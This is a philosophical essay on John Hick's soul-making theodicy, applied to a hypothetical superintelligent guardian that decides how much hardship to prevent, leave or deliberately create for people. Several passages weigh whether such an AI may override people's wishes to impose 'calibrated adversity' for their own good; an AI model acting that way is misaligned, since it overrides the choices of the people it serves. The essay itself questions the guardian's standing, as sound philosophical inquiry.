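# Soul-making theodicy and calibrated adversity under a superintelligent guardian

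## What is soul-making theodicy, and what has it to do with a superintelligent guardian?

Soul-making theodicy answers an old objection to belief in God, which is that a good and all-powerful God would not allow the suffering in the world. The British philosopher John Hick (1922–2012) developed it in his 1966 book *Evil and the God of Love*. Hick argued that God allows hardship because people can form good character only in a world where things can really go wrong. Much of his reasoning also applies to anyone who can prevent hardship and cares about the people who suffer it. If people ever build a superintelligent AI that is both powerful and benevolent, it would be in that position. It would have to decide how much hardship to remove from human life, and whether people would be worse for losing nearly all of it.

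### The problem of evil

Philosophers call the objection the problem of evil, and they use "evil" far more broadly than most people do. Nick Trakakis, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil*, counts a toothache as an evil, along with an early death, a lie and the denial of a vote. Michael Tooley summarizes the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Evil*. If God exists, God is all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect, and so could remove every evil, would know of every evil and would want every evil gone. But evil exists, so God does not.

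The weak premise concerns what a morally perfect being would want. Some goods may depend on evils, in which case removing all evils would remove those goods too. Tooley mentions the satisfaction of solving a hard problem after long frustration, and the patience and courage people may develop by struggling against obstacles. He therefore thinks critics of theism do better to argue from particular evils, and to conclude only that these make God's existence unlikely. His examples are animals that die in agony in forest fires and children who die slowly of cancer, where it is much harder to see what good the suffering could serve.

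Writers on the subject also distinguish moral evil, which comes from the misuse of free will (such as murder and lying), from natural evil, which comes from natural processes (such as earthquakes and leukaemia). The two can be hard to separate because human choices contribute to some natural harms, as when smoking causes lung cancer or careless planners build cities on geological faults. Trakakis therefore reserves "natural evil" for harm for which no agent other than God is morally responsible.

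A believer can reply to the argument with a theodicy or a defence. A theodicy gives the reasons that would justify a good and all-powerful God in allowing evil, and it has to be plausible. Trakakis requires it to fit common sense, accepted science and reasonable moral principles. A defence needs only a possible reason. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, for example, covers earthquakes and disease in his free-will defence by supposing that evil spirits cause them. Such a story doesn't help a parent who wants to know why a child has cancer, but Trakakis remarks that it may be "downright false" and still show that God and evil do not contradict each other, which is the purpose of a defence.

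Philosophers use "theodicy" and "defence" in slightly different ways. Plantinga reserves "theodicy" for an account of the reasons God actually has, while the philosophers of religion Richard Swinburne and William Hasker think this requires too much of the theodicist. Tooley calls an argument a defence if it shows that justifying reasons probably exist, even when nobody can name them.

### Hick's answer

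Hick developed his theodicy from an idea in Irenaeus, a second-century bishop of Lyon. In Hick's account, people began immature and God is still making them, whereas in the more familiar Christian account, which goes back to Augustine, people began perfect and fell. Hick saw the world as a "vale of soul-making", where people form moral and spiritual character through free responses to challenge. A world without danger or need would keep people comfortable but give them little occasion for courage or compassion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick* reports his favourite comparison, that people are like children whose parents want them to grow up, rather than pets whose owner tries to make their lives as agreeable as possible. Hick added that God must stay partly hidden, at what he called an epistemic distance, for people to respond freely. His account depends on the value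 judgement that goodness people have won by effort is worth more than goodness they were given.

### From God to a guardian

A superintelligent guardian is a hypothetical benevolent AI, far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field, that can prevent most human hardship and has to decide how much of it to prevent. No existing AI system could prevent that much hardship, and no one knows how to guarantee the benevolence that the thought experiment assumes.

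The problem of evil can arise without an omnipotent being. Tooley considers a deity well short of omnipotence and moral perfection that knows of many evils and could stop them. He thinks an argument much like the original applies, except that it starts only from the evils this deity could have prevented. A guardian fits this description closely. The conclusion would have to change, since people who lived under a guardian would doubt its goodness rather than its existence. Tooley also describes a version of the argument in which one grants that an all-powerful and all-knowing person exists and concludes from what that person allows that the person is not morally perfect.

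The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a good guardian would not prevent every harm. In *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), an essay about losing a childhood faith, he imagines someone who claims to have built a benevolent superintelligence. He asks it for a banana and no banana appears. That does not refute the claim, because good parents don't do everything their children ask either, and a person who got every wish at once would never have to plan or act. But few loving parents who hope for a strong and self-reliant child would let a toddler be run over by a car. There is a line somewhere between these two cases, and Yudkowsky allows that even a child can imagine arguing over where it falls.

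Hick and Yudkowsky both use parents as a comparison, and there may be no better one. Yudkowsky observes in *Free to Optimize* (2009) that people have almost no experience of being cared for across a large gap in intelligence, and that parenthood is the nearest thing to it. He also notes that some parents help so much that their children never become strong, for example by giving them a hundred-million-dollar trust fund. But the comparison fails in an important respect, because parents cannot foresee their children's lives or steer them in detail, and so much of what looks like parental restraint is only inability. A superintelligent guardian would have far fewer such limits, so when it did not intervene, that would more often be by choice.

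The theodicist's question is a practical one for the guardian. A theodicist starts from the world as it is and looks for reasons God might have had for making it that way. If those reasons turn out to be bad, the theodicist has only lost an argument, but a guardian with bad reasons for leaving a disease alone ought to cure it. A defence, which shows only that there might be some good reason to let a child die of cancer, is useless to the guardian because that possibility doesn't justify letting the child die.

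A guardian also could not easily defend itself by appealing to its superior wisdom, as some theists defend God. Stephen Wykstra compares people before God to a one-month-old infant, who cannot be expected to grasp why its parents let it undergo certain pains. William Rowe, whose argument from evil Wykstra was answering, replied that a chess champion has good reason to hide the plan behind a move, but God "isn't playing chess with our lives", and people who understood the reasons for their suffering would bear it better. This reply seems to me stronger against a guardian than against God, since a guardian could presumably explain itself. Its only excuse for silence would be that an explanation would undermine the suffering's intended effect.

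In one respect, a guardian can justify hardship more easily than God can. An omnipotent God can justify a hardship only if there was no other or better way to achieve the good that comes of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies* gives the example of a tornado that brings neighbours closer together. If a block party would have brought them just as close, their closeness does not justify the tornado. God could also have made people good from the start, whereas a guardian takes over people who already exist, with the psychology they already have, and can truthfully say that some better routes are beyond its power. But a guardian has no afterlife to offer. Hick expected soul-making to continue after death, so a life wrecked by hardship might still come right. If a guardian misjudges and a hardship breaks someone, it may never be able to make amends.

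The guardian's arrival would also complicate the distinction between moral and natural evil. On Trakakis's definition, a flood is a natural evil only if no agent other than God is responsible for it. If agents are responsible for what they knowingly allow, then a guardian that could have held the water back and knowingly did not is responsible for the flood, which is therefore no longer a purely natural evil. By the same reasoning, very few evils would still be purely natural.

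### Preventing, leaving and creating hardship

A guardian can prevent a hardship, leave it in place, or create it. Yudkowsky describes the present world as one whose challenges "are not calibrated to your skills". Viruses make people ill because viruses happened to evolve, not to teach anyone a lesson. Calibrated adversity is hardship whose kind and amount someone has chosen in order to help the person facing it develop. A teacher calibrates adversity by setting a hard but manageable problem, and a guardian does so when it could remove an obstacle but keeps it because the struggle will do someone good. A guardian that keeps the same obstacle out of respect for a person's wishes is not calibrating adversity, even if the person notices no difference.

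How much hardship a guardian would have to create depends on how much ordinary hardship remains. Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia*, considers the extreme case of a "solved world", where no practical purpose still requires human effort. Such a world might have few useful struggles for a guardian to leave in place, so a guardian that wanted people to struggle might have to invent them.

Three hardships show how different the choices can be.

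- **A failed examination.** A student works for a year towards a professional qualification and fails. The hardship here is frustration. A guardian could prevent it by tutoring everyone to the required standard, or more crudely by lowering the pass mark. Human beings designed this obstacle in the first place, the student bears most of the cost, and there is usually another sitting.
- **A dangerous sea crossing.** A sailor sets out in a small boat in a bad season. A guardian could turn the storm aside, forbid the voyage, or let the boat go and pull the sailor out if it sinks. The rescue leaves the waves and the fear but takes away the risk of death, and whether what remains is still the kind of danger that calls for courage is not obvious.
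- **A neighbour's grave illness.** A woman falls seriously ill, and the man next door learns patience and compassion by looking after her. A guardian could cure her this afternoon. If it waits for the sake of his character, she pays for his improvement.

The illness is the hardest of these to defend. Many philosophers accept a victim-centred constraint, which requires that suffering be justified by a benefit to the sufferer and not only to others. The student and the sailor might gain something from their own troubles. The sick woman might too, but a cure would do her more good than her neighbour's compassion.

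### Four separate questions

The argument from "hardship builds character" to "a guardian should arrange some hardship" could fail at several points. Whether hardship builds character at all is a question of fact. Even if it sometimes does, whether a guardian could set the right amount is a separate question. If failing an exam makes some students more persistent, the guardian would still need to know which students a failure would help, which it would crush, and how severe a failure each could benefit from.

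Even if the guardian can do that as well, the student may find out that the failure was arranged, and a person who would persist against a real obstacle may merely resent a staged one. So designed hardship might fail where the same hardship, met by accident, would have worked.

Even if the hardship works, the student can still ask what gave the guardian the right to impose it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, raises the same difficulty about AI systems generally: when may a system resist what a person wants for the sake of that person's longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing? Evidence that hardship works settles neither question. A guardian could be an excellent judge of what would make the student brave and still have no right to act on that judgment.

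Creating hardship to build character requires favourable answers to all four questions, but leaving a hardship alone can sometimes require fewer. A guardian might let the sailor go simply because the sailor wants to, whether or not the crossing improves anyone. That reason doesn't apply to the sick woman next door, who did not ask to be ill.

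## How does Hick argue that virtue needs a world of real challenge?

Hick published a short version of the argument in a student textbook, *Philosophy of Religion* (1963), and developed it at length in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). He revised the latter book in 1977 and restated its core in the essay "An Irenaean Theodicy". His position barely changed between editions. Ryzhakov (2024), in *Early John Hick on Theistic Religion and His Type of Theodicy*, finds that the most important change was an added chapter on newer work about free will.

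### Irenaeus and Keats

Hick took his outline from Irenaeus, who asked in *Against Heresies* (Book IV, Chapter 38), around the year 180, why God did not make people perfect from the beginning. Irenaeus answered that God could have offered people perfection, but they were too new to receive or keep it, just as a mother can give her baby solid food but the baby cannot eat it. In his account, people therefore start as infants and grow towards God day by day. In the previous chapter, he insists that God made people free and coerces nobody.

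In Genesis, God makes people in his image and likeness, and Hick credits Irenaeus with distinguishing between the two. In this view, people have the image of God from the start because they can think and choose. The likeness of God is a finished character, which they have yet to acquire.

The phrase "vale of soul-making" comes from an 1819 letter by the poet John Keats. He complained that "the misguided and superstitious" call the world a vale of tears, and proposed this name instead. Brinsworth Academy's *Theme 3C* (2022), a British school handout, includes his complaint alongside quotations from Irenaeus and Hick. British pupils often encounter the three together because, as Ryzhakov notes, the school curriculum introduces Irenaeus through Hick.

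Specialists object to that introduction. In *Against "Irenaean" Theodicy*, Hionides (2019) argues at book length against Hick's use of Irenaeus, and blames the problem on the gulf between scholars of Irenaeus and philosophers who discuss evil. Ryzhakov thinks Hick had too little justification for the label "Irenaean", or for sorting Christian thought into an Augustinian and an Irenaean camp. Ancient writers explained evil as an absence of good, a misuse of freedom and a form of divine education, and the same writer often used several of these explanations. Irenaeus also believed in a fall. In a passage quoted in Tyndale House's *Adam, again*, he writes that people lost the image and likeness of God in Adam and recover it in Christ. Hick treated the fall as a myth about the present human condition, so on his account people had no such likeness to lose.

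A further difference matters more for the argument. Irenaeus thought new creatures could not hold perfection, whereas Hick thought God could have made people morally perfect and had a good reason not to. Irenaeus also gives hardship little role in the chapter about infants, where people grow because Christ nourishes them like milk. He comes closer to Hick in the chapter on freedom, where he argues that people would hardly prize a goodness that God had planted in them without any effort of their own. According to AECA's *Koinonia 64*, he also taught that people learn from falling away from God. Hick can therefore fairly claim Irenaeus as a source for the ideas of immaturity, growth and freedom, but his claim is much weaker for the idea that God made the world dangerous so that people would grow. If the specialists are right, Hick's theodicy loses an ancient pedigree, but its reasoning is unaffected.

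### The argument in steps

1. God's purpose for people is that they should become good and come freely to know and love God. Keeping them comfortable is not the purpose.
2. People can come to God freely only if God's existence is not obvious to them.
3. Goodness that people build through their own choices, against difficulty and temptation, is worth more than goodness that God gives them ready-made.
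4. People can build such goodness only in a world with dependable laws, real dangers and difficulties, and the possibility of pain and failure.
5. Not even God can do what is logically impossible, so God cannot have the goodness without a world of that kind.
6. God will complete the process for everyone after death, and the result will justify everything that people suffered on the way.
7. Therefore a good and all-powerful God could have reason to create a world much like this one.

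Hick admitted that he could not prove the value judgement in the third step. He thought he could show only that God's purpose would fail in a permanent paradise, and he called this method negative theodicy. He did not try to show that each particular pain serves a purpose.

### Why God would make people immature

Hick divides the creation of human beings into two stages. First, evolution produces an intelligent, social animal that can respond to moral demands and tends to experience the world religiously. Then each person grows, or fails to grow, into the likeness of God through free decisions. Hemmingsen (2019), in *Soul-making and social progress*, raises the objection that a perfect God would make people perfect from the start. Hick needs two answers because people begin immature in two ways, not knowing God and not yet being good.

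Hick explains human ignorance of God by epistemic distance. If God had made people in his direct presence, his power and goodness would have overwhelmed them, and they could not have come to love him as independent beings. So God made a world that people can reasonably take to be all there is. Faith, for Hick, is an uncompelled interpretation of that world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also used this idea to argue against the traditional story of the fall. A creature living in God's direct presence would never have thought of rebelling, while one living at a distance would have been so likely to fall that nobody could fairly blame it.

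Davies (1976), in *Theodicy*, doubts that freedom requires epistemic distance. On the Christian account, accepting God requires giving up selfishness, trusting what is mysterious and being ready to suffer. Someone could be utterly convinced that God exists and still find this too much. Davies is surely right that people can know what they ought to do and not do it. But Hick could still reply that drivers slow down when they see a police car, which reveals little about their characters, and that an obvious God might get a great deal of that sort of obedience and not much love. This reply supports the claim that epistemic distance helps free faith, but not Hick's stronger claim that it is strictly necessary.

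Epistemic distance does not explain why people are morally immature, because, as Hick conceded, God could have hidden himself from people who were already perfectly good. Hick thought such people could be free, although many defenders of free will hold that beings who never did wrong would not be. He compared a perfectly good person in an environment without temptation to a body in Newton's first law of motion, which keeps moving in a straight line until something pushes it off course. In a world full of temptations, such a person would be free to sin but would overcome every temptation, as Christians believe Jesus did.

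In the 1963 textbook, Hick had given a different reply to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who had asked why God did not make people who always freely choose well. Hick compared such people to a patient acting on a hypnotist's suggestions. The patient feels free, and may be free in relation to everyone else, but not in relation to the hypnotist. In the later essay, Hick allowed that ready-made goodness was possible but rejected it because it is worth less. His argument then depends mostly on that value judgement. It also leaves God responsible for making people who are prone to do wrong, which Davies finds incoherent in a Christian theodicy because God would be producing what he opposes.

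### A world where nobody can be hurt

Hick thought that sceptics such as David Hume had mistaken the world's purpose. They treat people as finished creatures and judge the world by how comfortable it is, as if God were building a cage for a pet. Hick instead compares God to parents who want their children to grow up. The comparison explains the aim well, but it leaves open how much hardship there should be, since parents who want a child to be brave in the water start at the shallow end.

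Hick imagines a world without any possibility of pain to show that God's aim would fail in a paradise. In this world, a murderer's knife turns to paper and his bullets to thin air. A robbed bank fills up again with money, without causing inflation. Fraud and treason leave society undamaged. A climber who slips floats to the ground, and a reckless driver never hits anything. Nobody has to work, because idleness does no harm, and nobody has to worry about anyone else.

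In a world where no one could get hurt, the laws of nature would have to change whenever someone was in danger. Gravity would operate only some of the time, and the same object would be hard or soft depending on which was safe. Scientists would have no stable order to study. Hick compares life in such a world to a pleasant, aimless dream.

Courage and fortitude would have no point in such a world, since there would be no danger or difficulty. Hick says people could not even form the ideas of generosity, kindness, prudence, unselfishness and the self-giving love that Christians call agape. He doesn't explain each one, but the reasons are easy to supply. Nobody could be generous to people who lacked nothing, or kind to people who never needed help, and nobody would have to give anything up to be unselfish. Prudence would make no sense, because carelessness would have no bad results and nobody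 could predict what an object would do next. The philosopher G. Stanley Kane, whom Hemmingsen quotes, adds patience, perseverance, diligence and sympathy to the qualities that people cannot fully develop without some opposition. Hick even thinks right and wrong would disappear, at least if harming someone is an essential part of what makes an action wrong.

That last step is too quick, because a man who fires at his enemy without knowing that the bullet will vanish has still done something wrong, and so has a woman who breaks a promise that turns out not to matter. Hick's examples also deal mostly with physical and financial harm. A world without suffering would also have to be free of grief, jealousy and unrequited love, and to prevent those God would have to interfere with people's minds. If anything, this strengthens Hick's case, since a paradise where God alters people's feelings is much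 less attractive than one where God only protects them from injury.

Rescue on this scale would also end people's epistemic distance from God, because anyone who saw bullets vanish would soon conclude that someone was looking after them. A guardian would have no such reason to hold back, since people would presumably already know about it. It could also catch the climber in a net instead of suspending gravity. But the fall would do the climber no harm, so Hick's point about courage would still apply.

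### Opportunities for growth, and a life after death

Hick claims only that hardship sometimes improves people. Obstacles sometimes breed strength of character and calamities sometimes produce patience, but they also produce resentment, fear, selfishness and the disintegration of character. He could not say that hardship reliably improves people without giving up the idea that they form themselves by free responses, because if danger automatically made everyone brave, their bravery would have been installed by God.

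So people ruined by hardship are not direct counterexamples to his theory. They do show that soul-making fails constantly in this life, and Hick accepted that it could have only "a very partial and fragmentary success" unless it continued after death. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good* (1966), an extract from his book, he makes the much stronger demand that every life eventually be perfected and all suffering become a stage in the fulfilment of God's purpose. If even one life were finally wasted, God would be either not perfectly loving or not fully in control.

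Hick thinks that everyone will reach the same unending good in heaven, and that an infinite good makes any finite suffering on the way to it worthwhile. He rejects the idea that heaven compensates people for their suffering, which he dismisses as bookkeeping. Under that idea, those who had suffered most would enjoy the most bliss, and nobody would be due an endless amount. However, an infinite good would outweigh even finite suffering that had done nothing to bring it about. The size of the good therefore cannot justify the suffering by itself, and Hick still has to show that people could not have reached it without a world of this kind.

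Hick also worried about whether people could be happy in heaven if they remembered what had happened to them, or what they had watched happen to others. He thought universal forgiveness might transform these memories, or the journey might be so long that memories of earthly life fade away. Fading memory is an awkward idea for Hick because he values hard-won virtue for its history, and people who had forgotten the whole struggle could not tell whether their virtue was won or given. In *Death and Eternal Life* he later suggested that the journey might take a series of lives in other worlds, each ending in death. By then he was moving away from soul-making as an explanation of what a personal God had designed, though he kept it as an account of how people are transformed.

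The promise that everyone will be saved is hard to reconcile with freedom. Hick wrote that hell exists as a real possibility but is empty, which Davies found baffling. A writer might die before finishing an article only if something really could kill the writer. In the same way, people can refuse God only if they might actually go on refusing. If God guarantees that nobody will, some people may be saved without their free consent. And if God can save people that way, epistemic distance was not necessary for salvation, and God might have spared everyone the hardship.

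A defender of Hick could reply that, given enough time, nobody has to be forced to accept God. Suppose a person has some chance *p* of accepting God in any one life. The chance of refusing through *n* lives is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is only 1 per cent, about 37 per cent of people will still refuse after 100 lives, but only about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Each choice could have gone differently, yet almost everyone eventually accepts. The calculation assumes, though, that refusing never makes a person harder to win over. If each refusal halved the chance of accepting next time, someone who began at 1 per cent would have about a 98 per cent chance of refusing for ever. Hick himself says that hardship can embitter people, so he can hope that everyone will be saved but is not entitled to assume it.

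### Does virtue need suffering, or only risk?

Hick says virtue needs a world with real dangers and difficulties, but only the "possibilities" of pain, failure, sorrow and defeat. His critics tend to attribute a stronger claim to him. Davies reads him as saying that evil itself is a necessary condition of a loving relationship with God, and Hemmingsen reads him as saying that the more valuable kind of virtue can come about only as a response to evil. Hick's own claim is weaker because harm can be possible without happening, and a climber who could have fallen but didn't, for example, may still have been brave.

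Hick can argue that when many people face real risks, some will be injured. If 100,000 climbers each run a one-in-a-thousand risk of a bad fall, about 100 of them will fall unless someone steps in, and if someone always steps in, the risk isn't real. But the injuries are a by-product of the risk and don't contribute to the courage of the climbers who get down safely.

It is less clear that the risk has to be real. If a guardian has secretly decided to rescue the sailor in the small boat if it sinks, the sailor still needs as much courage as before. The benefit of facing danger seems to depend on how dangerous the situation looks at the time, and an all-powerful God could have kept the appearance of danger while secretly preventing the worst harm.

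Hick's best reply is that the illusion of danger would not last. Sailors would eventually notice that none of them ever drowned, and to keep them afraid God would have to fake shipwrecks, complete with victims and grieving families. Few Christians would want to defend a deception on that scale. But this reply rests on God's honesty and doesn't show that people need real danger to become brave.

People can develop many virtues without facing danger. Perseverance requires long and sometimes frustrating work, such as learning the violin. Honesty requires something to be gained by lying. Prudence requires dependable laws and something to lose, even if only a modest sum of money. Philosophers count frustration as an evil, so Hick has a good case that a world in which people develop these virtues must contain some evil, though it could be very mild.

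Compassion and forgiveness are harder to provide for, because a person can forgive only a real wrong, and compassion for someone who isn't suffering is a mistake, however kindly meant. Readers feel for characters in novels, so people might become compassionate without meeting much real pain, but they could not put that compassion to its proper use. Here Hick's argument does apply to actual suffering, such as that of the sick woman next door.

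Even where virtue does need suffering, Hick's picture of the paradise doesn't show how much. The philosophers Edward Madden and Peter Hare accuse him of an all-or-nothing fallacy, because he offers a choice between a pet's cage and the world as it is and ignores everything in between. Hick did say that a world without our particular trials would have to contain others, which may be true, but those could be milder.

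Hemmingsen argues that if people need sickness and crime to become good, they ought not to get rid of them completely, even if they could. Hick might answer that no society will ever remove all adversity, since people will go on quarrelling, having accidents and dying. Hemmingsen replies that this still limits how far a society should improve, and that if a gentler society could produce just as much hard-won virtue, God should have started with that one.

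Hick can avoid the first half of this by holding only that virtue needs effort, temptation and some real risk. He could then welcome a cure for every disease, but he could no longer explain why God allowed the diseases. A guardian has no past diseases to explain, so it could take the same view without this problem.

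## Is virtue won through struggle worth more than virtue given ready-made?

Hick concedes that God could have made people both free and good from the start, so his theodicy depends on the judgement that goodness won through struggle is worth more. A guardian that arranged hardship would need a similar judgement. If ready-made virtue is just as good, a guardian that knew how to make people brave directly would have no reason to let a sailor face a storm.

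### What the judgement claims

Hick offered no proof that virtue won through struggle is worth more than virtue given ready-made. He hoped, in a passage that Hemmingsen quotes, that readers would find this judgement as compelling as he did. That is acceptable, since arguments about value have to rest on some unproved judgement. But a judgement that rests on its appeal has to remain appealing when people look closely at cases, and Hick's description of hard-won goodness mixes different things together.

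In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, John Hick says that goodness won through struggle contains the strength of temptations overcome, the stability that comes from many right choices, and a responsible character that comes from "the investment of costly personal effort". Strength and stability are features of the person as she is now, so an all-powerful God could presumably create someone who already had them. But effort is a fact about the person's past, and nobody can be created having already made an effort.

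The wording of the alternative can also make the choice look easier than it is. In *God and the Problem of Evil*, Earp describes Hick as comparing a person who freely resists temptation with one whom God "programmed only to do right". Few people would admire the second person, but "programmed" suggests that she cannot do otherwise or does not understand what she is doing, and Hick's concession rules that out. The fair comparison is with someone who has always seen the reasons for acting well, cared about them and been free to ignore them.

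Hick's theodicy requires a very strong preference for hard-won virtue. Hemmingsen, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Clement Dore, notes that Hick assumes such virtue is valuable enough to outweigh the suffering that makes it possible. Someone might prefer a handmade table to an identical factory-made one and still not think it worth the carpenter losing a thumb. Similarly, a reader could agree that hard-won virtue is better and still reject the theodicy.

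### Cause, ingredient or source of admiration

The claim that struggle makes people good could mean that struggle causes virtue. It could also mean that struggle is part of what virtue is, so that someone who had never struggled could not have any. Or it could mean only that struggle makes virtue more admirable, as a bad leg makes a climb more admirable. People often shift between these claims, but evidence for one may not support the others.

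Hick needs more than the claim that struggle causes virtue, because an all-powerful God could produce virtue without struggle. The claim might be enough to justify a guardian in imposing adversity, if the guardian had no gentler way to produce the same character.

If struggle is part of virtue, Hick's position is much stronger. EBSCO's reference article *Evil and the God of Love by John Hick* finds that Hick makes a similar assumption alongside his value judgement, namely that God can make perfect persons only through their willing cooperation, not by decree. The article objects that this would limit God's power. But if ready-made virtue is a contradiction in terms, like a veteran who has never served, being unable to create it need not limit God's power. Hick cannot easily give this reply, however, since he grants that God could have made people morally perfect.

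In *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defines a virtue as an acquired excellence. Acquiring one takes time and work, so nobody could get a virtue from a machine that transforms people at the press of a button. On this definition, given virtue isn't virtue. But the definition doesn't settle whether a given trait is worth less than an acquired one. A woman whom God made kind yesterday would still be kind to her neighbours, and they could reasonably want more of her kindness even if philosophers refused to call it a virtue.

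### Aristotle and Foot on difficulty

Aristotle gives a reason to doubt that struggle is part of virtue. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he ranks the virtuous person above the merely self-controlled one. Suppose two married men turn down the same affair. The self-controlled man badly wants it and holds himself back, whereas the temperate man does not want it. On Aristotle's view, an inner struggle shows that a person's desires do not yet agree with his judgement.

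Aristotle agrees with Hick about how people usually become good. They become just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building, and he says that virtue, like craft, is concerned with what is harder. But virtue is difficult mainly while a person is acquiring it. Courage is a partial exception, because even a fully brave person may find it painful to face death, and the better his life is, the more he has to lose.

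People think that a really good person finds it easy to act well, yet they also think that someone who acts well when it is hard shows more virtue. The British philosopher Philippa Foot argues in her essay "Virtues and Vices" (1978) that whether difficulty makes an act more virtuous depends on where the difficulty comes from. If a man is poor and could steal without being caught, his circumstances make honesty harder, and he shows more virtue by being honest. If he finds honesty hard because he is always eyeing other people's property, the difficulty only shows that he is not very honest, since a thoroughly honest man would never have thought of taking it. Foot reasons similarly that sympathy makes helping easier but is itself part of charity, so a warm-hearted helper does not rank below a cold one who has to force himself.

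Her distinction is a problem for Hick, who speaks of challenge and temptation together. A storm at sea is a difficulty in the sailor's circumstances, and he can show great courage by facing it. A tendency to put himself first is a flaw in his character. It is good for him to overcome it, but he is then repairing a defect that, on Hick's account, God made him with.

The difficulties that add to virtue are difficulties in acting now, and a person who was given virtue can face those too. Two equally honest people might live in the same poverty, one having learned honesty over twenty years and the other having always had it. If both leave money they could easily steal, Foot's test gives no reason to say that one acted more honestly. Hick himself imagines a perfectly good person who meets temptations and overcomes them all. Foot helps to explain why good people might need a world with challenges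 in it, but she does not show why they should have to start out bad.

Foot also describes virtues as corrective. Courage matters because people are prone to run away, and industriousness because they are prone to be idle. Hick might say that creatures with no such tendencies would need no virtues. That may be so, but it is a point about human beings in general, and it doesn't follow that each person must have spent years giving in to fear before she can count as brave.

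### Two people with the same character

The best way to find out what history adds to a virtue's worth is to keep everything else the same. Ruth was bad-tempered at twenty and spent forty years learning patience, mostly by losing her temper and regretting it. A powerful being created Dora yesterday with Ruth's present character. Dora has no false memories, but she knows as much as Ruth about anger and how to handle it. Tonight each will sit up with a confused and abusive patient. They will be equally kind, for the same reasons and with the same ease.

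The patients have no reason to prefer either Ruth or Dora. A hospital might prefer to hire Ruth because she has a record and Dora has none, but a record is only evidence of character, and we have stipulated that their characters are the same. Both deserve credit for what they did tonight, but Ruth also deserves credit for having made herself into a person who would do it.

But for much of those forty years, Ruth shouted at people. Hick talks about overcoming temptations, but people who become virtuous through struggle have usually given in to many temptations first, often hurting others. Ruth's children might be proud of how far she has come and still wish Dora had been their mother.

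The example also shows that Hick cannot be using "intrinsically" in the strict sense of the philosopher G. E. Moore, for whom a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing is like in itself. In that sense, two identical characters have the same intrinsic value, whatever their histories. Hick has to mean either that hard-won virtue is worth valuing for its own sake partly because of its history, or that a whole life with the struggle in it is better than one without.

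Most people would rather own a Rembrandt than a perfect copy, even if nobody could tell them apart, and they aren't simply confused. But they don't think the original is better painted. Likewise, someone can prize Ruth's patience because she gained it through struggle, without thinking her more patient or better to have around than Dora, who was given hers ready-made.

### Whether given virtue is really one's own

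A defender of Hick may say that Dora's patience is not really hers. Alfred Mele gives an influential example of this sort in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works very hard because of values she developed over many years. Beth is just as talented but more easygoing. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he has brainwashers study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, approves of her devotion. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and that Beth isn't, although their minds now work alike in the relevant ways.

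Many readers share his reaction, but it doesn't establish Hick's claim that virtue won through struggle is worth more. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to think about her own values and overrode the ones she had, whereas Dora had no earlier values to override. Beth's case is therefore a stronger objection to a guardian that improves adults in their sleep than to a God who creates good people in the first place.

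Mele's explanation doesn't require struggle either. It requires a history in which nobody tampered with the person, and people could have one without suffering very much. A man who grew up kind in a kind family, without finding it hard, was never brainwashed and can rightly call his kindness his own. Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher of free will, held that people are responsible for acting on motives they identify with, however they came to have them. If Frankfurt is right, Dora's patience is as much hers as Ruth's is.

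### God's goodness, and a better start

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hick's claim that acquired virtues are better is hard to reconcile with the belief, held by Christians and other theists, that God did not acquire his. It would be odd if a reformed gambler's goodness had some value that God's lacked. Aristotle thought it ridiculous to imagine gods facing danger or repaying loans, and he ranked their condition above virtue.

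Hick could reply that nobody gave God his goodness, whereas Dora got her patience from her maker, so perhaps goodness is valuable because it comes from oneself. That is a reasonable answer, but it places the value in authorship rather than struggle. It explains what is wrong with being made good by somebody else, but it doesn't show that becoming good has to hurt.

Hemmingsen accepts Hick's value judgement for the sake of argument and asks how much struggle virtue must involve to count as hard-won. He imagines a scale on which 0 is complete moral immaturity and 100 is perfection. One person starts at 0 and earns all 100 points, while another starts at 99 and earns only the last one. If value depends on the distance covered, the second person's virtue is worth less, and any society that gives its children a better moral start makes their eventual goodness less valuable. But if the last point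 is enough to make virtue hard-won, God could have started everyone at 99 and spared them nearly all the suffering.

An intermediate cutoff that requires people to start at 50 or lower looks arbitrary. Hemmingsen also considers the idea that hard-won virtue is a different kind of character from given virtue. He replies that an all-powerful God could then create people with that character already, so the extra value has to lie in the process.

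Hick could avoid the dilemma by saying that longer struggles add value at a diminishing rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that perfection is 100 points, that earning *g* of them adds 10√*g* units of value to what ready-made perfection would have, and that each point earned requires one unit of suffering. A person who starts at 99 then comes out 9 units ahead of someone made perfect (10 − 1). One who starts at 75 comes out 25 ahead (50 − 25), the best possible result. One who starts at 0 gains 100 and suffers 100, and so ends up no better off than someone made perfect. Other numbers would give other answers. But to justify starting people at the bottom, Hick needs the value of further struggle to keep up with the added suffering over the whole distance, and his judgement does not imply that it does.

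This calculation also suggests that a guardian could partly agree with Hick. It could think that people should do some of the work of becoming good and still give children the best start it could. Parents likewise want their children to make some of their own mistakes, but hardly anyone raises a child to be cruel so that she will have more to overcome.

### Achievement without disaster

The philosopher Gwen Bradford offers perhaps the best argument that difficulty is valuable for its own sake. In *Achievement* (2015), she holds that an achievement must be difficult and brought about competently, not by luck. A task is difficult because of the effort it takes, so the same climb can be a greater achievement for one person than for another. Effort is good, she argues, because it exercises the will, and using the will well is part of an excellent human life. This is a form of perfectionism, the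 view that some traits and activities are objectively good for people.

Bradford's account fits Ruth well, because she set out to change something difficult and succeeded after a great deal of effort. Her life therefore contains an achievement that Dora's doesn't. But Dora is only a day old. She could still write a symphony, learn Chinese or work for thirty years on a cure for a disease, all of which would exercise her will. If effort is what's valuable, a world of people who were good from the start could still contain a great deal of it.

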